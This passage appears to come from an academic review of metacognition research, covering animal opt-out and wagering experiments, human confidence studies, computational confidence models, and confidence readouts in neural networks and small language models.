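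Crystal and Foote answer that some reward remained. The monkeys had previously earned food for the joystick movement that now meant opting out. Opting out also avoided 20-second time-outs, and in Crystal and Foote's simulation a moderate tendency to opt out produced the most food per minute. Smith and colleagues reply that opting out speeds up food only if the animal declines the right trials, so it must have some way of detecting difficulty. That is correct, but weak tendencies to choose either answer would be enough to signal difficulty.

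In the deferred-feedback study of 2006, Smith and other colleagues gave two macaques sparse-dense trials in blocks of four and withheld all feedback until the end of each block. Each monkey then received all its rewards before any time-outs, so it couldn't tell which answer had earned which result. One monkey still opted out adaptively, even with new density ranges for which it had never received immediate feedback on the hard boxes. This was the monkey described earlier that skipped most often around its own switching point at level 9.

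In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (2012), the psychologist Mike Le Pelley argued that simple reinforcement learning could explain results from experiments with deferred feedback. Deferring feedback weakens the link between an answer and its reward but doesn't remove it. Suppose a monkey works in blocks of four trials and gets 75% of trials right. A block in which it answers a given trial correctly brings 3.25 rewards on average, while a block in which it gets that trial wrong brings 2.25. A learner that credited every answer in a block with the block's total could slowly learn which answers were rewarded.

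This may well explain how the monkey learned the task, but it explains less well which boxes the monkey skipped. A learner with accurate estimates of the reward rates would not have skipped levels 6 and 13 equally often, since the monkey was nearly always right at level 6 and usually wrong at level 13. The model could fit this result only if learning was incomplete in a way that happened to match the monkey's own switching point.

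Crystal and Foote use the flat-threshold model instead. They infer the strengths of "sparse" and "dense" from how the monkey answered, and those strengths fall as the choice becomes harder. If the two are equal at level 9, the model predicts the most skipping there. But at level 13 the monkey usually gave an answer that wasn't rewarded, so the inferred strengths measure how strongly each answer attracted the monkey rather than what was rewarded. This version of the associative model is close to Carruthers's proposal that the monkey compares plans of different strengths.

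Later, Justin Couchman and colleagues switched monkeys from judging density to judging quite different features, such as the length of lines or the flatness of ellipses, again without immediate feedback. The monkeys continued to opt out of the hardest trials. Associations with particular densities can't explain that transfer, but a tendency to opt out when the evidence for either answer is weak can explain it.

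### Choosing before the test appears

In most of these tasks the monkey sees the test and the opt-out key together, but in Hampton's 2001 experiment two macaques had to decide whether to take a memory test before seeing it. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture and waited. On two thirds of trials it then chose whether to take the test, and on the rest the test was compulsory. The test was to pick out the picture from four. A monkey got a peanut for a correct choice, nothing for a wrong one, and a less attractive food pellet for declining.

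The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take. One monkey also declined tests more often as the delay rose from 12.5 to 200 seconds, and its advantage on chosen tests was largest after the long delays. On some trials Hampton showed no picture, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They worked with new pictures every day.

The monkey decides whether to take the test before seeing it, so it cannot have wavered between the test's options. This answers the objection that opting out depends on cues an observer could also see. The opt-out response also doesn't compete directly with the answers. Noticing how long it had waited wouldn't explain why a monkey did better on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same delay. Hampton mentions one narrow exception, that the monkey might recognise a general state of alertness, perhaps from its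 posture, but the picture would have to trigger that state, since the monkey declined the test when there was no picture.

Hampton tentatively favours introspection. Crystal and Foote reply that the strength of the memory trace is enough to explain the result. When no picture appears, the most recent trace comes from the previous trial and has had a long time to fade, so it is weaker than the constant tendency to decline the test. They ask what evidence shows that the monkey represents its memory as weak, rather than just having a weak memory, and the experiment doesn't supply any. But it does mean that an associative explanation has to use an internal signal as its stimulus, which is very different from avoiding a picture that has led to errors.

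Abel and Baker, the macaques in the earlier four-picture memory test, show why trace strength is a good candidate. Both declined more often when the test picture came from the middle of the list, where memory was worst, but they declined most often when the picture had not been in the list. Abel found those trials hard, but Baker usually got them right and would not have declined them so often if it had been tracking its chance of success. A badly placed cut-off might explain this, because an unseen picture contacts a weak trace, and Smith could fit Baker's choices with two cut-offs on a scale of trace strength. Hampton suggests that Baker may instead have answered these trials slowly and used its slowness as a cue.

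*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) extends the result to a more abstract kind of memory. Six macaques saw a series of pictures and judged which of two had come first. They were most accurate when many pictures had come between the two, declined the test more often when few had, and did better on tests they chose to take. The paper concludes that the monkeys introspect about how reliable their memories are. But two pictures seen far apart are likely to differ more in trace strength, so a small difference in strength could itself lead a monkey to decline.

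In 2007, Nate Kornell and colleagues reversed the order by having monkeys answer first and then bet a large or small number of tokens before learning whether they were right. The monkeys bet more after correct answers, and kept doing so when the experimenters changed the task from perception to memory. Neither competition between answering and betting nor cues from particular stimuli can explain these results. But the monkeys also answered more slowly when they were wrong and when they bet low, so slowness could have guided their bets in both tasks.

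### Capuchins and tokens

Capuchins, a group of South American monkeys, easily learn to tell stimuli apart but rarely opt out of trials. In a 2009 study, Beran and colleagues gave six capuchins two versions of the sparse-dense task. A third response earned food for middle densities in one version and only skipped the trial in the other. The capuchins quickly learned to use the "middle" response but hardly ever skipped. Beran and colleagues then removed the easiest boxes and lengthened the time-out to 90 seconds, long enough for about 30 correct answers. Five of the six capuchins still hardly ever skipped.

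Smith and colleagues take this as evidence against associative accounts of opting out, since capuchins clearly form associations. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the "middle" response earned food and skipping did not. An associative learner would have had a direct reason to choose "middle" but only an indirect reason to skip.

The longer time-out gave the capuchins a much better reason to skip. Suppose a capuchin earns a pellet every 20 seconds on average. It loses one pellet during a 20-second time-out, so by the formula given earlier it should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 1/2. With two answers available, it should never skip. During a 90-second time-out it loses 4.5 pellets, which raises the threshold to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Five capuchins did not make that adjustment, so they may have been insensitive to the delay, tolerant of risk or unable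 to detect which boxes were hard.

In a 2016 study by Beran and colleagues, capuchins opted out more often with six options than with two, and the rate of reward did not seem to explain the difference. This favours the explanation that capuchins tolerate risk. They could have learned to skip more often when they saw more options on the screen, but the result still weakens the claim that they lack the signal macaques use.

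In a 2014 study, Alexandria Zakrzewski and colleagues varied how much macaques had at risk. A monkey earned tokens for correct answers and lost all of its tokens if it made a mistake, but it could cash them in instead of answering. The macaques cashed in more readily when the trial was hard and when they had more tokens to lose.

A simplified version of the task shows why this is sensible. A monkey with n tokens can cash them in now, or answer once more and then cash in n + 1 tokens if it is right. It should answer only if

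p(n + 1) > n, or p > n/(n + 1)

With one token, answering is worthwhile only if the monkey's chance of being right is above 1/2, and with four tokens the chance must be above 0.8. The same stimulus may therefore be worth answering early in a run but not later. A single learned value for each stimulus can't produce this pattern, though an animal could in principle learn a separate value for every combination of stimulus and tokens. A monkey would need much less training if it combined two first-order quantities, the strength of its belief about the stimulus and the number of tokens on the screen.

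### Waiting for a reward

An opt-out test gives only one yes-or-no response per trial, and researchers can't tell whether the animal would have been right on the trials it skips. Adam Kepecs and colleagues avoided both problems in 2008 by measuring how long rats waited for a reward. A rat smelled a mixture of two odours and had to go left or right depending on which was stronger. If it chose correctly, the reward arrived after a delay, but the rat could leave early and start another trial. Rats were more willing to wait after correct choices than after errors, even when the mixture was the same.

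As the mixture became easier, the rat became more willing to wait after a correct choice and less willing after an incorrect one. Kepecs and colleagues also recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in evaluating outcomes. The firing of many neurons followed the same pattern before the rat had learned whether its choice was correct.

A simple model in which the rat has only one piece of evidence about the odours can also explain this pattern, even though it looks as if the rat realises its mistake when it gets an easy trial wrong. In the model, the boundary is at zero and the true mixture lies at distance d on the positive side. On each trial, the rat perceives d plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of this perceived value determines the rat's choice. Its size measures how strongly the evidence favours that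 choice and determines how long the rat waits. The table gives the average size.

| Distance from boundary (d) | Average strength when right | Average strength when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the mixture is easy, only large noise can push the evidence across the boundary, so the evidence usually ends up only just across. Mistakes about easy mixtures therefore tend to come with weak evidence. At a distance of zero from the boundary, neither answer is better, and a correct choice is luck.

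Every number in the table measures how far the odour seems to lie from the boundary. Fleming and colleagues call Kepecs and Zachary Mainen's proposal a "direct-translation" model. In this model, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence, so the waiting doesn't show that the rat represents its own decision.

The result excludes a model in which each mixture has one learned value, as Proust's use of it showed, but not the behavioural economic model, which attaches payoffs to the stimulus as perceived. In that model, the expected payoff of the better response also rises with distance from the boundary, so it could produce the pattern in the table too.

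Recordings in monkeys suggest that evidence and confidence are closely connected. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes an experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen in which macaques judged the direction of moving dots with an eye movement. On some trials, the macaques could take a small but certain reward instead. The researchers recorded from parietal neurons whose firing builds up with the evidence for a direction. The same firing also predicted opting out, since the monkeys tended to take the certain reward when it stayed at an intermediate level.

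Other findings suggest that waiting depends on brain areas that aren't needed for the choice. In a later study by Kepecs's group, inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the relation between waiting and accuracy but left the rats' choices as accurate as before. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, a 2019 study of rats that judged the orientation of visual patterns, found waiting time to be a much better measure of confidence than reaction time. When the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, was inhibited, waiting time no longer depended on the quality of the pattern. Inhibiting part of the amygdala shortened waiting overall.

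*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* (2022) reports a similar result in four macaques that waited for rewards after perceptual and memory decisions. Over 20 days of testing, all four distinguished their correct answers from their mistakes in both tasks by how long they waited. Magnetic stimulation of a prefrontal area impaired this ability without a comparable loss of accuracy.

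These studies count against the view that a single signal in the brain controls both the animal's choice and how long it waits. But they are compatible with a first-order explanation in which one brain area holds a copy of the evidence and uses it to decide how long to wait. Damaging that copy would impair the waiting but not the choice, even if the copy represented only odours or patterns.

### Chimpanzees and infants

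Chimpanzees have shown a comparable measure of confidence without special training. In 2015, Beran and colleagues gave three chimpanzees a computerised memory test in which food for a correct answer appeared briefly at a separate dispenser and was lost if the chimpanzee didn't get there in time. All feedback was delayed, so the chimpanzees had to decide whether to go to the dispenser without knowing if they had answered correctly. They tended to go after correct answers and not after mistakes.

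Because the movement came before any feedback, the chimpanzees were not reacting to a sound that signalled success. They could still have relied on how quickly they had answered or, as Carruthers and Williams suggest, just judged that they had touched the right picture.

Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider used similar measures with infants too young to describe their own thoughts. In 2016 work, 18-month-olds watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes and, after a delay, indicated where they thought it was. They persisted longer with their choice when it was correct. Goupil and Kouider also recorded the brain activity of 12-month-olds and found a voltage change after mistaken choices that resembles the one adults show after errors.

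In a second 2016 study, Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Kouider tested 20-month-olds on their memory for a hidden toy. Some of the infants could ask for help by looking at a parent. They asked selectively and made fewer mistakes than infants who didn't have this option.

An infant who strongly believes that the toy is in the left box has a reason to keep searching there, and one whose belief is weak has a reason to stop or look for help. It is harder to explain the brain response to errors by the strength of a belief at the moment of choice, because the response requires something to compare the action with what the infant should have done. But evidence about the toy or the target can keep arriving after the infant acts, and a conflict between that evidence and the action could cause the response without any representation of having made a mistake.

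### Pooling the studies of other animals

*Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 opt-out studies of 55 rats, pigeons, crows and honeybees. On average, the animals declined the hardest trials about 30 percentage points more often than the easiest. They were only 6 percentage points more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.2).

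The second figure is more informative, because an animal could decline more hard trials just by learning which stimuli were hard. The advantage was about 10 points in rats and 2.5 in pigeons, though the result for pigeons was not reliably different from zero. It was about 9 points in tests of perception and 2 in tests of memory, where it was again not reliably different from zero. Among animals other than primates, the evidence is therefore weakest in tests of memory, where opting out is hardest to explain as a response to an outside stimulus.

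The studies behind this average had very different results, and more than 90% of the variation between them reflected real differences rather than chance. The meta-analysis includes three rats from Foote and Crystal's study but leaves out the five that did not decline, so it probably overstates how common the behaviour is in rats. Qu and colleagues conclude that the four species can monitor uncertainty, but they accept that associative learning or other simple mechanisms might explain the results.

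Some of the studies included a transfer test. In one, four of ten honeybees continued to opt out appropriately in a new task. That is better evidence than frequent opting out in a familiar task, but it comes from very few animals.

Qu and colleagues also reviewed tests of information-seeking, in which an animal can look for hidden food before it chooses. All of the ravens, about 85% of the scrub jays and none of the horses succeeded at least once. To show that the species as a group did better than chance, Qu and colleagues compared these results with an expected success rate of zero. Almost any successes, even lucky ones, would exceed that rate, so the comparison is weak evidence of metacognition.

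The best tests of this kind come from primates. Macaques bent down to look through a set of tubes when they had not seen where an experimenter hid the food, and usually chose a tube at once when they had seen it hidden. The experimenters gave them few trials and balanced their earlier experience, so learning during the test is an unlikely explanation. Hampton still allows that knowing where the food was might have drawn a monkey straight to it, so that the monkey searched only when no other response was stronger. Subias and colleagues report no significant differences between species of great ape, though gorillas sometimes behaved slightly differently, possibly because they were more sensitive to physical effort.

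### Whether any experiment tests precision

Most of these experiments made trials harder by moving the stimulus closer to a boundary or by letting a memory fade. A test of precision weighting requires changing the amount of noise while keeping the stimulus at the same distance from the boundary, and few of the experiments did this.

The waiting model shows why. If an odour is at a distance of 1 and the standard deviation of the noise doubles from 1 to 2, the rat's accuracy drops from about 84% to 69%, but the average strength of its evidence on correct trials rises from 1.29 to 2.02, because noise makes extreme values more common. A rat that waited according to this raw strength would wait longer when its perception was worse. If the rat first divided the evidence by the standard deviation, the average would fall from 1.29 to 1.01, and it would correctly wait less. An experiment of this kind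 could show whether rats take precision into account, but not that they represent it, because waiting, like opting out, needs only the scaled evidence.

An experiment with mice comes closer to the question. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) had mice listen for a change in a series of sounds. The same sounds predicted reward well in some blocks of trials and poorly in others. The mice responded later when the sounds were less reliable. They were sensitive to the statistics of the sounds and did not rely only on the rewards they had received. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the adjustment.

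The mice evidently adapted when Marmur and colleagues varied how well the sounds predicted reward, which a fixed response to each sound cannot explain. But a mouse could represent that reliability as a fact about the sounds. A better test would change only the mouse's own processing, as in the example of attending more or less closely to a bird.

Simple conditioning fails in at least three cases. Conditioning to outside stimuli cannot explain why Hampton's monkeys, choosing before the test appeared, did better on the memory tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take after the same delay. Learned reward rates do not explain why one macaque skipped boxes near the density at which it switched between its own two answers. A fixed value for each odour does not explain why rats waited longer after correct choices than after wrong ones about the same mixture. A precision-weighted first-order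 account can explain all three, because the strength of a memory trace, a perceived density or an odour can vary from trial to trial. None of the experiments described here rules out this account.

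## Experiments on human confidence and on artificial networks

A monkey can opt out of a trial but cannot say how sure it is. People can do both, so experimenters can test whether the two abilities occur together. With an artificial network, researchers can also read every internal signal, and they know how the network was trained.

### Opting out and reporting confidence

In *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019), Nicholson, Williams and colleagues gave 21 autistic adults and 22 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ an opt-out task like those used with animals and a confidence task. Carruthers, a co-author, expected the difficulty with mindreading that is common in autism to affect only the confidence task.

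In the opt-out task, participants had three seconds to click the longer of two lines, or the patch with more dots. A correct click earned 10 pence and a wrong one lost 10 pence. Clicking a red arrow skipped the trial at no cost. In the confidence task, they made similar judgements without the arrow and then answered "Are you confident?" Answering "yes" earned 10 pence if the judgement was right and lost 10 pence if it was wrong, while answering "no" left their money unchanged. Each task had 60 scored trials. Everyone did the opt-out task first, so that the confidence question would not suggest a strategy for skipping.

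The score for opting out was the average difference between the two stimuli on the trials a person took, minus the average difference on the trials they skipped. A high score meant that the person skipped the hard trials. The score for confidence was a measure of association called gamma:

G = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a and b are the numbers of "yes" answers after right and wrong judgements, and c and d are the corresponding numbers of "no" answers. If someone says "yes" after 36 of 42 right judgements and 11 of 18 wrong ones, their gamma is (36 × 7 − 11 × 6) / (36 × 7 + 11 × 6), or about 0.58. A gamma of zero means the person's confidence has no relation to their accuracy.

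In both groups, the trials people skipped were harder than the ones they took, and the groups did not differ reliably in how well they chose which to skip. The autistic group's gamma was lower by about two thirds of a standard deviation, although both groups judged the lines and dots equally well. Across all 43 people, the correlation between gamma and the opt-out score was 0.12, which is not reliably different from zero. Scores on two mindreading tests accounted for about 14% of the variation in gamma and less than 1% of the variation in the opt-out score.

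This is the pattern Carruthers predicted. But the comparison between the groups doesn't count against Proust, because she also thinks opting out needs no concepts of mental states. The low correlation is harder for her to explain. If feelings of uncertainty guide opting out and also inform what people say about their confidence, people who are good at one task should tend to be good at the other.

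But 43 people are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated. With that sample size, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.19 to 0.41. That range includes 0.38, the correlation between mindreading and gamma, which Nicholson and colleagues treat as evidence of shared resources. The opt-out score was also imprecise. Autistic participants took 94% of the trials and skipped only about four each on average, while the others took 87% and skipped about eight. Anyone who never skipped got a score of zero. Each person also judged lines in one task and dots in the other, which could have lowered the correlation further.

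The payoffs help to explain why skipping was so rare. By the earlier opt-out formula, a participant should answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds (0 + 10) / (10 + 10), or 1/2. With two possible answers, someone who cared only about average winnings would therefore never skip. Those who did skip presumably disliked losing money more than they liked winning it; a person who minded losses twice as much would have a threshold of 2/3. The opt-out score thus partly reflects attitudes to loss. This fits Carruthers's view that feelings about risk drive skipping, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well people monitor their uncertainty.

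Saying "yes" in the confidence task had the same payoffs as answering in the opt-out task, but people said "yes" on only 76% to 80% of trials, so they apparently treated the question as more than a bet.

Nicholson and colleagues conclude that adaptive skipping need not involve metarepresentation, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming macaques skip without it. Carruthers and Williams add that anyone who credits people with a separate kind of metacognition for each task must give up the idea that the monkeys' ability is a first step towards human self-awareness.

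Later experiments by Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, avoided some of these problems by replacing opting out with a bet. After each judgement, the participant chose a high or a low stake, as monkeys had done in Kornell's experiment, so the bet and the confidence report both came after the answer. Among 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents, the autistic group gave less accurate confidence reports but did not bet significantly less accurately. In a second experiment, non-autistic adults did these tasks with or without an additional task that required mindreading. The additional task made their confidence reports less accurate but had no significant effect on their bets. A third experiment added other secondary tasks to test whether distraction alone was responsible.

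This is better evidence than the correlation, because the experimenters interfered with mindreading directly instead of relying on differences between people. It suggests that spoken confidence depends on mindreading and that betting does not, but it doesn't show what betting does depend on. Nicholson and colleagues suggest that an easy judgement feels good and that people who feel good take more risks. Proust could accept this explanation, though she would call the feeling metacognitive.

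### Computing confidence from one signal or two

In *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, Fleming and Daw ask what a system would have to compute to judge its own decisions. Suppose dots on a screen move right or left. A person registers a noisy value x, which averages 1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1. The person presses "right" if x is positive and "left" if it is negative.

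In the *first-order* model, x determines both the choice and the confidence. If the two directions are equally likely, the probability that the choice is correct is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

A value of 0.5 gives a confidence of 73%. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because the person always chooses the direction that x favours. A system of this kind could be unsure of its answer, but it could never judge, as people often do, that it had probably just made a mistake.

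A *post-decisional* model adds evidence that arrives after the choice. If x was 0.5 and a second, equally noisy value is −1.5, the total is −1 and confidence in "right" drops to 12%, so the person now thinks the answer was wrong. The later evidence continues the same stream that led to the choice, so the choice itself gives no further information about the dots.

In Fleming and Daw's *second-order* model, the decision and the confidence depend on two separate values, which may be correlated. The part of the system that computes confidence has no direct access to x, only to its own value, c, and to which key the person pressed. Suppose that c is also accurate to within a standard deviation of 1 and that its noise is unrelated to the noise in x. If c is 0.5, the probability of "right" based on c alone is 73%. The person's presses are correct 84% of the time, so a press of "right" raises that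 probability to about 94%. If the person pressed "left" instead, confidence in that answer would be 66%, even though c favors "right". If c were 1.5 and the person had pressed "left", confidence would be only 21%, and the person would notice the error.

A report of a definite mistake rules out the simplest first-order model but not the post-decisional one. To separate the post-decisional model from the second-order model, an experimenter has to test whether acting changes confidence when the evidence stays the same, because the press itself gives the system new information only in the second-order model.

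The second-order model also allows the confidence value to be much noisier than the decision value. Fleming and Daw give the example of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex guess well above chance about things they say they cannot see, but have a poor sense of which guesses are right. The rats may be a similar case, since inactivating their orbitofrontal cortex impaired their waiting but not their choices.

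The model is second-order because it uses separate values for deciding and for judging the decision. This describes its architecture, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about content. That is because Fleming and Daw write that the system infers the decider's state, and they contrast this with "passive sensitivity to the difficulty of the decision". Their formula does treat x as unknown and averages over its possible values.

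But a system can give the right answers without representing x. In the example, it needed only the value of c, which key was pressed, and the fact that presses are right 84% of the time. It could even have learned from feedback how confident to be for each combination of c and key. The resulting estimate is about whether the pressed key matches the direction of the dots, which is a fact about an action and the world. Fleming and Daw present their model as an account of what the brain computes and leave open how it does so. A brain could therefore fit the model without representing x. Showing that it does represent x would require separate evidence, such as activity that followed the inferred value of x and that the brain used for some other purpose.

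Fleming and Daw also point out that the same calculation applies when one person judges another's decision. This is consistent with Carruthers's view that people understand themselves by mindreading, but doesn't establish it, because separate brain systems can solve problems of the same mathematical form.

### Expecting a clear signal

None of these models shows whether people learn to predict how reliable a signal will be before it arrives. Granier and colleagues left it to experiments to test whether such expectations affect subjective confidence. *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* (Olawole-Scott and Yon, 2023) reports three such experiments.

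In the first experiment, 34 people judged whether clouds of dots moved left or right and reported whether they were confident or guessing. Colour predicted how clear the motion would be. For one person, 52% of the dots in a blue cloud might move together, and 4% in a green cloud. Olawole-Scott and Yon did not tell people what the colours meant. After 160 training trials, they began to mix in clouds of both colours in which 28% of the dots moved together. These test clouds were equally clear, so any difference in responses between the colours had to come from what people expected.

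People were confident on 71% of the test trials when the colour predicted clear motion and on 64% when it predicted weak motion, but their accuracy did not differ reliably between the two conditions. The effect was smaller in a second experiment with 34 new people and harder test clouds, at 46% against 42%. The two effects were 0.52 and 0.36 standard deviations of the difference between conditions.

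Precision weighting predicts this combination of results. In the earlier opt-out calculation, doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowered confidence in the same signal from 73% to 62%. The answer stayed the same because scaling a number up or down doesn't change its sign. So expecting clear motion can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate.

Olawole-Scott and Yon raise a simpler explanation, in which people learned only that they tend to do well on blue trials. To test this, their third experiment dropped the confidence ratings. On the test trials, its 62 participants also made no decision about direction and only rated how clear the motion had looked, from 0 to 1. They gave the same clouds an average rating of 0.600 when they expected clear motion and 0.582 when they expected weak motion. The difference is small, but it was consistent enough across people to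 be statistically reliable (0.47 standard deviations). It is hard to explain by an expectation of answering correctly, because the clarity ratings had no correct answer.

Olawole-Scott and Yon fitted a learning model to these ratings. On each trial, the model's estimate of signal strength is a weighted average of the current evidence and the expected strength for that colour, and this estimate becomes the next expectation. If the expectation has a weight of one quarter, a test cloud with a strength of 0.28 seems to have a strength of 0.34 to a person who expects 0.52, and 0.22 to a person who expects 0.04. Across participants, the predicted and observed sizes of the effect correlated at 0.73. Peters and Azimi Asrari's proposal has the same structure.

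These experiments show that expected signal strength affects confidence and how clear things look. They are less direct evidence about precision as inverse variance, because the model learns the average strength of the motion rather than the spread of errors. They also do not count against the first-order reading, because a person who has learned that blue clouds move coherently has learned something about blue clouds, and "how clear was that motion cloud?" is a question about the cloud.

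The brain-imaging follow-up, reported in Olawole-Scott's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Meta-beliefs about the senses*, manipulated variance more directly. She drew the directions of the dots from a narrow distribution to make clear clouds and from a wide one to make ambiguous clouds. A coloured shape indicated which kind to expect, but it was misleading on some trials. She then used a computer to classify which kind of cloud a person was seeing from their brain activity. Classification was more accurate from area MT, which processes visual motion, and from the insula, which other researchers have linked to monitoring uncertainty, than from two frontal regions. Accuracy in the insula was higher when the cloud was unexpected, while expectation made no reliable difference in MT.

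Olawole-Scott suggests that the insula may carry "precision prediction errors", which would correspond to the second-order errors in Granier and colleagues' model. The pattern fits, because when a clear cloud follows a cue for an ambiguous one, the errors are smaller than expected and the second-order error is positive. When an ambiguous cloud follows a cue for a clear one, the second-order error is negative. On expected trials it is close to zero for both kinds of cloud, so it would not distinguish them. However, an activity pattern that distinguishes clear clouds from ambiguous ones could represent how the dots are moving.

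The thesis also reports that expectations change how clear spoken voices seem. In one of its two speech experiments, people more prone to hallucination-like experiences relied less on the cues, but the other experiment found no reliable relationship.

### Reading confidence from a network's energy

A predictive coding network has prediction errors at every layer, so it might contain information about its own mistakes that its final output lacks. Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, tested this in a small network of 2.1 million parameters that sorted photographs into ten classes. The network was discriminative, meaning that it was trained to choose the right class.

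The usual measure of a classifier's confidence comes from its *softmax* output, which turns ten output scores into ten probabilities. If "cat" gets 0.7 and "dog" gets 0.2, the margin between them is 0.5. Cacioli's energy probe instead fixes the output at "cat", lets the rest of the network settle, and records the total energy, which is mainly the sum of the squared prediction errors at each layer. It repeats this for the other nine classes. The class with the lowest energy is the probe's answer, and the gap between that energy and the next lowest is its confidence.

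The probe seems to consult the whole network, but Cacioli gives an argument that it mostly recovers the softmax output. The network begins by passing the image upwards once, and settling then changes almost nothing. In one test, it lowered the energy only from 25.09 to 25.07. Errors in the lower layers are therefore nearly the same whichever class the probe tries, and they largely cancel when it subtracts one energy from another. The main difference comes from the layer just below the output. If h is that layer's activity for the image and gₖ is the activity that class k predicts there, then

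Eₖ ≈ ½‖h − gₖ‖² + a part that is nearly the same for every class

Training brings h close to gₖ for the correct class. If the images in each class scatter around gₖ with the same spread in every direction, the squared distance measures how improbable class k is given the image. The softmax output estimates the same probability, so the energy gap is approximately

E₂ − E₁ ≈ ln(p₁/p₂) + residual

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest softmax probabilities. For 0.7 and 0.2, the logarithm is about 1.25. The residual comes from the rest of the network, and nothing in training makes it larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cacioli therefore expected the probe to perform like softmax with some noise added.

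Cacioli tested how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. After 25 passes through the training images, the probe scored 0.766 and softmax scored 0.871. The probe also scored lower in every other comparison, including one with an ordinary network to which he had added top-down predictions after training (0.767 against 0.777). He used only one random starting point and 1,280 test images. His argument is also approximate, and he acknowledges that it depends heavily on the assumption that training has aligned the two kinds of activity.

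In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), Cacioli repeated the comparison with ten random starting points and three ways of training the network. The standard method uses cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The second method replaced cross-entropy with squared error, and the third used bidirectional predictive coding, in which predictions run both up and down the layers.

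| Training | Energy probe | Softmax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, cross-entropy | 0.760 | 0.842 | −0.082 |
| Standard, squared error | 0.799 | 0.836 | −0.037 |
| Bidirectional | 0.832 | 0.824 | +0.008 |

The probe did slightly better than softmax in all ten bidirectional networks, which is weak support for the idea that two-way processing gives a network information about its own mistakes. Cacioli had decided before the experiment that the test would be fair only if the bidirectional network's internal activity moved at least ten times as far during settling as the standard network's. It moved only 1.6 times as far, and the top-down errors made up less than 1% of the energy.

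Cacioli attributes much of the original gap to cross-entropy, which made the output scores about 15 times larger and seemed to favour softmax. When he divided the scores by about 15, the softmax result for the standard networks fell from 0.841 to 0.789, closing two thirds of the gap. But the averages in the table suggest that the gap narrowed mostly because the probe improved. From the standard to the bidirectional networks, the probe gained 0.072 while softmax lost only 0.018. A less favourable score for softmax cannot explain the probe's gain.

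None of these networks learned precision. In the standard ones, the average squared error at each layer counts equally, and the energy has no term for precision. The bidirectional networks gave top-down and bottom-up errors different weights, but Cacioli chose the top-down weight from four candidates before the main experiment and then kept it fixed. He explicitly excludes networks with learned observation noise from his argument. Assuming that every class has the same spread also leaves precision out.

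The studies therefore show that having prediction errors throughout a network adds little or nothing to its confidence under these conditions. They do not test whether a learned precision would add something. Testing that would require a network like those of Granier and colleagues or Baskakovs and colleagues, images that vary in noise, and a check on whether the precision signals predict mistakes that the softmax output misses.

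### Language models that predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small language models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. These models are a useful contrast because the training target was each model's own accuracy, though they are not predictive coding networks and have no explicit precision weights.

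When Yax and colleagues asked the untrained models for an estimate, the answers barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, a readout from the models' internal activity correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on new topics. Part of the increase may come from using a readout instead of a verbal answer.

Yax and colleagues then asked whether the readout tracked accuracy or consistency. Accuracy is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, and consistency measures how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong. A model that assigns 91% to one wrong option and 3% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.03 but a consistency of about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

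On medical questions, one model's readout correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too high for questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialities. Across the models, the readout followed accuracy on questions similar to the training questions and consistency on less similar ones.

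Yax and colleagues call following consistency first-person metacognition because the model reads off a property of its own state. They compare following accuracy to how an outside observer might learn which topics a model is good at. Carruthers could accept the finding but deny that it shows metacognition. A strong preference for one option resembles a strong belief that it is correct, and a readout could depend on that strength without representing the belief.

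The training procedure also complicates the first-person description. It adjusted a copy of each model to predict the original's accuracy, and the copy could no longer answer questions. Strictly speaking, the predictions came from a different network that shared most of its connections with the original.

### Telling a hard input from an unreliable system

In all these studies, a confidence or precision signal could reflect how hard the input is or how well the system is working. Suppose fog adds a variance of q to a network's readings, and independent noise in the network's own units adds a variance of s. The total variance is q + s. If q = 3 and s = 1, or q = 1 and s = 3, the total is 4 and a precision learned from the errors is 0.25, so the precision alone can't show how much of the noise came from the fog and how much from the network.

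An experiment therefore has to change q and s separately. The experimenter can change q by blurring the image, and s by adding noise to a network's units or giving a person something else to attend to. The two changes should reduce accuracy by the same amount. A signal about the input should fall when the image is blurred and hold steady when only the internal noise increases. A signal about the system's own state should do the opposite. If a signal falls equally in both cases, it tracks overall reliability and the question remains open.

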